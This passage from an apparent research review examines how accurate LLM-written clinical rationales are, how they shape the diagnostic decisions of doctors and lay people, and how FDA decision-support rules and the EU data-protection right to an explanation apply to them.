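Hospitals will more often have a poor image than none. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), researchers gradually damaged images with blur or noise until MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, was no longer reliable. At that point, it still gave an answer in 16% to 100% of the cases it had originally got right, depending on the images and the type of damage. Training can reduce this behaviour. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), small open models answered 45% to 88% of questions as if an unsuitable image supported the answer.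 Extra training cut the average to about 9%, but the models then declined 3.5% to 25% of the questions they should have answered.

### How far the errors have fallen

*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of progress in reading images. The exam's questions are not publicly available online, so models are less likely to have memorized them. Two radiologists rated the models' image descriptions for 94 questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, averaged 2.5 or less on 35 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, released eight months later, did so on 13.

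Two other models from November 2025 improved less. The researchers also tested the three newer models without images and with images from a different question:

| Model | Poor descriptions (of 94) | Right answers with the images | Right answers without images | Right answers with the wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 83 | 72 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 75 | 76 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 75 | 73 | 69 |

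Only Gemini 3 Pro did much better on these questions with the images than without them. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and 34 poor descriptions, so at least 15 of its 75 right answers (20%) came with a poor description. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share calculated the same way is between 2% and 16%. Jin and colleagues reported 27% for GPT-4V, but by a different standard, since their graders could mark a description down for missing minor details. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly two thirds fewer poor descriptions than its predecessor, while GPT-5.1 did no better than that older model. All these models are now at least a year old, and current ones probably read images better.

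Written reasoning has improved too. Savage and colleagues found false logic in 18% of GPT-4's rationales for right answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) compared GPT-5's reasoning on an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons with the official explanations. The reasoning fully matched the explanation for 42 of 44 right answers. The two studies used different exams and grading methods, and only one reviewer graded GPT-5, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

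*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) also reports a close match between answers and reasons. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning always differed by less than three points. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but an LLM that recognizes a disease from its typical pattern can still write good textbook reasons for it. Still, the result suggests that right diagnoses now rarely come with very bad reasoning.

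Models do less well when graders check for missing content. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports an average score of 8.2 out of 10 for the reasoning of 17 models. They earned 91% of the available points for explaining their diagnosis, but only about 77% for considering alternatives and for summarizing the case. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), experts listed in advance what a good response had to contain. Three models met 87.5% to 100% of the requirements for format and style, but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. The second study's results were much less favourable partly because a response can omit the most important inference even when everything it states is true.

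The omissions often concern other possible diagnoses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a 2026 test of 21 models by Rao and colleagues. The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing alternatives early on, and they tended to settle on one disease while others were still possible. *VeriDx* (2026) reports a different failure when information arrives in stages, as it does on a ward. Many models reached acceptable diagnoses, but along the way they listed too many possibilities and did not narrow them down when new results arrived.

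### Whether the sources support the claims

Some rationales cite published evidence, as AMIE's care plans do. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the question of whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. It argues that a list of citations often shows only whether the sources exist, and does not always show that reliably.

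In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven LLMs. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

GPT-5's references in the orthopaedic exam were much weaker than its reasoning. Singh and Chandrasekhar could not find some of them, and others existed but did not support the claim. These problems affected 7 of the 44 right answers (16%) and 22 of the 44 wrong ones (50%). They also affected 5 of the 12 citations to clinical guidelines, the source a doctor might trust most.

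Wrong answers had bad references more often, so checking a reference helps a doctor judge whether the answer is right. GPT-5 answered 78% of the questions correctly. If a doctor confirms that the reference supports the claim, her estimate of the chance that the answer is right should rise from 78% to 86%. If she finds that the reference is invented or irrelevant, that estimate should fall to about 53%. But Singh and Chandrasekhar needed medical databases and sometimes a librarian to check references, and few doctors have time for that during a clinic.

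Developers can make checking easier by giving the LLM the relevant documents and requiring it to quote them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) with 14 LLMs, 222 questions and four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The larger models almost never invented quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best models' quotations fully supported between 72% and 78% of their claims.

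Usually the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 stated that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the guideline sentence it quoted recommends the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks. Details missing from the quotations were often correct. When another LLM searched the passages Claude had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Of about 7,000 claims with genuine quotations, the LLM judge found only two that the quotations contradicted.

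This is a large improvement on the earlier studies, though under easier conditions. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers, whereas Wu and colleagues' models had to supply their own sources. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

### What a doctor can catch

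One of the Japanese exam questions shows which errors a doctor is likely to notice. A pregnant woman has a cyst in her left ovary with a nodule on its wall, which can be a sign of cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign diagnosis, which two of five newly qualified radiologists missed. GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the right, a mistake a doctor could easily see with the scan open. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule. A doctor who checked only what Claude had written would not learn that there was a possible cancer to rule out. She would have to read the whole scan herself to catch the omission, which is the work she hoped to avoid by using the model.

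Even a visible mistake is hard to catch for someone who cannot interpret the image. In Jin and colleagues' study, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92. There were only nine physicians, each in a different specialty, so specialty may account for some of this correlation. Still, a family doctor who asks an LLM to read an electrocardiogram because she cannot read it well would plausibly have trouble noticing that the explanation is wrong.

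Doctors also have little time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a trial in a primary care clinic where researchers withheld the LLM's reasoning from doctors, largely because it was too long to read before seeing the patient. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they check an LLM's output by comparing it with what they know, rereading it, asking the LLM more questions, judging how reliable its sources are, or trusting their gut feeling. Gut feeling and rereading mostly test whether a text is plausible, and a description of a missing X-ray can pass both.

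Doctors may not agree on which answers are easy to verify. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence did best on every measure, including the quality of its sources. But when different physicians judged the same pair of answers for verifiability, their agreement was only 9% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 23% to 38% on the other measures. The study was designed to show about two thirds of the physicians the answers without citations, and the median comparison took about two minutes, so most of them were judging how verifiable an answer looked without trying to verify it.

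All this limits Zohny's argument but does not refute it. Rationales are worth checking when each claim comes with evidence that a doctor can read in seconds, such as a laboratory value or the exact guideline sentence. Current LLMs can supply much of this evidence if developers require it. For images, the benefit of checking depends on the doctor's skill at reading them. A doctor who checks the text can still miss a finding that the rationale omits. Before adopting the system, a hospital therefore has to measure omissions by having specialists list what each rationale should have mentioned. The hospital can also remove the images from a set of test cases and count how often the LLM still describes them.

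## What rationales do to clinicians' and patients' decisions

A rationale with gaps or errors may still lead a doctor to the right diagnosis, and a sound one may make her overconfident, a danger Babic and colleagues warned about in 2021. Researchers can measure how rationales affect decisions by giving people similar advice with and without reasons and comparing what they decide. The results depend heavily on whether the advice is right. Reasons that make advice more persuasive can help people avoid mistakes, but they can also increase over-reliance (or automation bias), following a model's advice when it is wrong.

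### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

The most favourable evidence comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans per case. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

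The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group of 24 worked without an LLM. The others saw advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, which was the default output (24 radiologists); the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each (30); or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis (23).

Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the default output. Compared with no LLM, the default output added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The 7.2-point advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, this advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

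The default output in Spitzer and colleagues' study averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, although they describe it as a diagnosis without an explanation. The chain of thought averaged 189 words, so to some extent they compared a short explanation with a long one.

### Better reasons or better advice?

GPT-4 also diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked for a chain of thought, compared with 15 with the default prompt. One more correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 4.5 points, if 90% of them followed it and all of them would otherwise have been wrong. Better advice could therefore account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

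The researchers tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the default output. But when they compared only the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the chain of thought had no significant benefit. Accuracy on those cases seems to have been 94% with the chain of thought, 96% with the list, 90% with the default output and 78% without an LLM. The paper's sentence is garbled, but these figures fit the group sizes exactly if there were eight such cases. With scores this high, a better explanation had little room to help, so the result is only weak evidence against a benefit.

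The radiologists' responses to right and wrong advice are more informative. The ranges below cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations:

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

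Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the chain of thought as with the default output. The study's conclusion that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors is therefore true only in comparison with the list. The chain of thought did make radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses, and they accepted those slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect (94%) than when it was correct (91%).

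Savage and colleagues' results suggested that doctors could catch a model's wrong answers by spotting flaws in its reasoning. The radiologists show no sign of having done so, but GPT-4 was wrong about only four cases in the chain-of-thought format, and these may not be the same cases it got wrong in the other formats.

The list did much worse. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and most radiologists adopted it anyway. In three of those cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, which discourages readers from thinking of others. This is a useful warning because listing alternatives is standard medical practice and seems like a safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists.

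### Lay people judging moles

Another experiment isolates the effect of explanations better, because the advice was the same whichever explanation came with it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and a neural network's predictions were right for ten of them.

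Some people saw only the prediction and the network's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a paragraph by GPT-4V. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
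| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The detailed figures come from the preprint, but the lead author, Orson Xu, gives the same two main results, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from his department, Columbia DBMI.

Compared with the prediction alone, the text made the gain about 1.6 times as large and the loss about 1.4 times as large. It mostly gave the AI more influence, since the loss would have shrunk if the text had helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them judge whether it is correct.

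For example, the network called a harmless but unusual mole melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale for the prediction was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole looked abnormal. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited vague criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

People also trusted low-quality LLM explanations. When the prediction was right, these explanations helped them more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did. Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

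### When the text is worth having

The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is that proportion, then:

average change = *p* × gain when right − (1 − *p*) × loss when wrong

With ten right predictions out of 12, this gives about 7.7 points for the LLM text and 4.7 for the prediction alone, which agrees with the measured results. The text adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 6.5 when it is wrong, so the two formats break even when

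4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), or *p* = 57.5%

When the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, lay people do better on average with the LLM text than with the prediction alone, and below that they do worse. But by the same formula, the AI has to be right 61% of the time before lay people do better with the LLM text than with no AI at all, and 63% of the time for the prediction alone. So on this measure, whenever the AI's prediction would help lay people, adding the LLM text would help them more.

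However, average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm may only lead to an unnecessary appointment. At the study's accuracy of 83%, the LLM text loses its advantage if a mistake caused by wrong advice is more than 3.7 times as bad as a mistake that right advice prevents. Most of the benefit of AI assistance in the experiment also came from harmless moles, for which accuracy rose by 11 points. Because half the photographs showed melanoma, the overall gain of 6 points implies a rise of only about 1 point for melanomas.

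The calculation also assumes that people would react to each right or wrong prediction in the same way however accurate the AI was overall. They might not, especially if they discovered that it was often wrong, though a patient at home usually has no way to find this out.

### Were the physicians resilient?

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The physicians had no patient histories and could not examine the skin. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With the AI, which was right in roughly 79% of cases, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

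Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the LLM text, the smallest gain of the four formats. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the study does not establish that explanations made clinicians less accurate.

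Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. This conclusion is doubtful, because an accuracy of 11.5% could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on the AI too much, but her accuracy would have stayed the same.

The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But each participant saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would miss all of those cases about 69% to 78% of the time, so the label often fits people who simply found the cases hard.

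This also complicates the study's finding that deferential participants did worse without the AI. Xu and colleagues take that finding to mean that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. They may be right, but the definition of "deferential" would produce some of this pattern even if nobody followed the AI.

The LLM text more clearly improved how well the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with the LLM text, and the text helped even when the AI's prediction was wrong. A physician who can tell when she is probably wrong can order a test or consult a dermatologist, so this could help patients even if her first diagnosis is no better. But when the prediction was wrong, the text made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

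### Text, heat maps and what clinicians prefer

A chest X-ray experiment gives better evidence about how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because the participants could read the images reasonably well. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, none of them specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

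Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. Text made people more willing to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was wrong but its explanation contained relatively few errors, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. An explanation can describe an X-ray correctly and still use that description to support the wrong finding. A doctor who checks each statement against the image may then become more confident in a wrong answer. To contest an LLM's reasons, as Zohny hopes they will, doctors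 therefore need to check both whether the reasons are true and whether they support the conclusion.

Combining text with a saliency map worked best when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor explanations accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. Readers who see a map highlighting an irrelevant part of the chest may realize that something is wrong, even when the text sounds reasonable. But when the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, participants tended to do slightly worse with text and a map than with no explanation.

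Participants nevertheless liked the text. More than three quarters ranked it first or second among the four conditions. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, found a similar preference among 32 clinicians, most of them nurses. A model predicted from admission notes whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. The clinicians saw four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by the model's attention weights, similar past patients, and GPT-4's written reasons for and against the prediction. Fifteen preferred GPT-4's text and 12 preferred LIME. Eighteen agreed that GPT-4's text increased their confidence, and 12 said the same of LIME.

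Hou and Wang removed examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, and they did not test whether the explanations improved decisions. Their participants said text could help staff communicate with each other and with patients, and some asked for confidence levels or references to clinical protocols. The survey is a good guide to what clinicians want to read, but the X-ray experiment shows why a hospital should not choose a format on that basis alone.

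### Why the experiments disagree

Radiologists did best with an LLM's reasoning, while primary care physicians gained least from LLM text. The two groups saw different kinds of text. GPT-4 gave the radiologists its own diagnosis and wrote its reasoning before the answer, so it could use the written steps to reach a better diagnosis. For the primary care physicians, GPT-4V acted like Lim and colleagues' hired rhetorician, explaining a separate network's prediction and arguing for it whether it was right or wrong.

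But the source cannot fully explain the difference. The radiologists did not reject more wrong diagnoses with the chain of thought than with the default output, which they should have done if an LLM's own reasoning exposed its mistakes. The AI in the X-ray experiment also explained its own findings, and its explanations increased over-reliance. But it wrote them after choosing the findings, so the order of answer and reasons might matter more than whether one model produced both.

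Expertise probably matters too. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians were attempting difficult skin diagnoses from photographs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists, also working in their own specialty, had an accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Even among these specialists the effect varied, with 34 improving and 20 getting worse.

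Expertise does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which would have encouraged trust.

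The tasks also differed in how much bad advice could measurably lower accuracy. Lay people were right about 70% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could fall noticeably, while the primary care physicians were usually wrong even without bad advice and had little room to do worse.

Chance may account for much of the remaining disagreement. The two experiments with physicians have overlapping confidence intervals for the effect of LLM text, so a true advantage of 0.3 to 4.4 points over the plainer format would fit both. In that case, the radiologists' larger gain could have come partly from GPT-4's extra correct diagnosis.

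A better experiment would give all the doctors the same diagnoses, but show some of them the LLM's own reasoning and others a second LLM's argument for the same diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues made a similar swap when they tested whether explanations help to predict a model's answers. Running the experiment with both specialists and generalists would show whether the source of the text or the reader's expertise matters more.

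### Trials of wrong advice

Other trials measured how physicians respond to an LLM's usual mix of advice and reasons, without varying the explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

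Physicians could ignore ChatGPT and use other resources, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. The group given the errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and 18.3 points lower for naming the right diagnosis first. Half the cases contained errors, so if all the harm occurred in those, reasoning scores on them were about 28 points lower on average. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

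*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for LLM second opinions, describes two earlier studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of them contained errors.

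A doctor can give the same wrong answer as an AI by coincidence, without having followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. In the rest, it still produced suggestions, but the physicians could not see them.

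When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8%. Similarly, the 30% of wrong chain-of-thought diagnoses that radiologists appeared to follow probably includes some mistakes they would have made alone.

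With the assistant, physicians were also more likely to include the right diagnosis in their first three (74.6% versus 62.3%), and consultations took 10.7% longer. The comparison favours the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what happens when doctors read the sources an LLM cites. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers and sources from an LLM system called CORA. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

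Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer made a large difference. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support CORA's and 35% of the time if at least one did.

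The 35% is eight of 23 decisions, so it is imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think a source supported it. In that case, the citation did not cause her to change her mind.

The published counts also show that the doctors often trusted CORA too little. In 219 decisions, either CORA's answer or the doctor's first answer was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), while the doctors' final answers were right in 141 (64%). Even among the 75 where no source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50. If the doctors had always switched to CORA's answer, they would have been right on 87.5% of all the questions instead of 82.6%.

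That does not make automatic agreement a good policy in a clinic, where the LLM may lack information the doctor has. But a method that only makes doctors more reluctant to change their minds would preserve their mistakes as well as their correct answers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers' most common design recommendation is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested the order of presentation in both their experiments, and more participants were deferential when the AI's prediction came first. The largest increase among physicians, 19 percentage points, occurred with LLM text. But the 153 physicians were spread across eight conditions, so this increase represents only about four people, and the measure of deference has the problems already described.

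Order made no significant difference to overall accuracy once everyone had seen both the photographs and the predictions. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's opinion improves diagnosis is therefore weak, although doing so might reduce particular errors.

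It may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. An early suggestion may prompt a doctor to ask a question or order a test she would not otherwise have thought of, but once she has settled on a diagnosis she may already have stopped investigating.

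Deciding first did not fully protect the physicians who used CORA either. They all answered before seeing CORA's answer, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 17 of 48 decisions.

The software must also keep the doctor's initial diagnosis from the LLM. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested LLMs on cases presented either alone or with a clinician's good or poor assessment. As the title indicates, the clinician's input can steer the LLM toward accurate or harmful recommendations. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia" may get her own opinion back with new and convincing reasons for it.

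On the ward with the sepsis alert, having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the alert would only partly help, because the model's input already includes the order for blood cultures, which reflects what the doctor suspects. To get a more independent opinion, the hospital would have to run the model without that order.

Other remedies follow more directly from the experiments. For images, developers can show a saliency map beside the text, since the combination reduced over-reliance on the AI in reading chest X-rays. They can also avoid long lists of diagnoses unless the doctor asks for one. Xu and colleagues suggest short explanations for routine cases and more evidence when the doctor and the AI disagree, including findings that conflict with the AI's suggestion. They also suggest getting another person's opinion when the AI has substantially changed a doctor's initial assessment.

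Patients need different protection because they usually have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's and no training to judge its reasons. In Columbia DBMI's account, Xu says a health chatbot should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. He would like it to help patients prepare for an appointment by working out what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. Neither of his experiments tested such a chatbot, so it is unknown whether patients would find its admission of uncertainty as persuasive as a confident explanation.

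## What medical device rules and data protection law require

American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check the basis of its recommendations. European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. A written rationale might help meet either requirement, but because the two serve different purposes, a rationale that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

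### The American exemption

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
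4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency applies these criteria. The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

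Some LLM products cannot qualify, however good their written rationales are. A product that reads X-rays fails Criterion 1, and a chatbot that advises patients fails Criterion 3. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that the researcher Bill Lotter sees two use cases in the updated guidance as a reversal of the 2022 version. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided it meets the other criteria. The rules still apply to software that analyses the image itself.

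Criterion 4 matters most for rationales. The FDA recommends that developers tell doctors what the software is for, which inputs it needs, roughly how it works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also give relevant details about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers should provide this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. Most of this background describes the product as a whole, so a rationale about one patient could supply only a small part of it.

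At a town hall in March 2026, an FDA official said that an LLM function may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations (FDA transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The agency therefore does not exclude LLMs, but it does not accept a rationale as enough in itself.

The guidance gives two examples of software that fails Criterion 4. The first suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer describes the intended users and the 100,000 training cases, but the software fails partly because doctors cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". The second ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because doctors get neither the full study reports nor an indication of which studies best match the patient. An LLM that cites invented or irrelevant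 references would have a similar problem.

### The sepsis alert under American rules

Under the guidance, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional is a device. It fails Criterion 3 or 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent recommendations, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Adding a rationale to the alert on the ward would therefore not exempt the software, though the hospital could still use it as a regulated device.

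Urgency depends on the decision as well as the setting. At the town hall, the FDA official said that neither use in acute care nor predicting harm within 24 hours automatically makes software a device.

To see how Criterion 4 would treat the rationale itself, suppose the woman recovers and goes home. Two weeks later, an LLM suggests that her doctor consider tests for a lingering infection. Its rationale cites her fever and raised lactate on the ward, but the old blood culture order influenced the suggestion most. This time the doctor can take the time to look up the results, read the guideline and decide.

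If the developer also supplied the recommended background information, the product might well meet Criterion 4. But omitting the culture order would count against it, as the mammogram example suggests. The guidance also recommends that software make clear how it applied its logic to the individual patient, so the FDA has some interest in the reasons that actually affected the output.

However, the guidance contains no test of whether the stated reasons actually produced the LLM's output, such as removing the culture order and running the LLM again. It mentions usability testing in some cases, but the official said the agency had no specific recommendations for it. Usability testing could show that doctors understand a rationale without showing that it is faithful. Criterion 4 also concerns what the software is intended to do, and the experiments on over-reliance show that doctors who can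 check advice may still follow it when it is wrong.

### The European ruling on automated decisions

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22) arose from a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

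The Court of Justice has held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data and let them understand which of their data the system used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The right applies however complex the system is.

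The Court required a faithful account, though not a complete one. Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation was easy to read but did not account for the result that led to the refusal. The Court held that the company had to explain how it had reached that result.

The Court also suggested that, for a profile like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A hospital could produce the same kind of explanation for an LLM's output by rerunning the model on altered records.

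But a true statement of this kind can still mislead. If a hospital told the woman on the ward only that normal breathing would have cleared the alert, it would be correct about the model but would leave out the culture order, which contributed more to her score. To meet the Court's standard, the hospital would probably have to mention the order too.

The ruling may not apply to her, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most clinical AI falls outside this category because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight is meant to protect patients, but it can weaken their claim to an explanation. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that use health data, generally requiring explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

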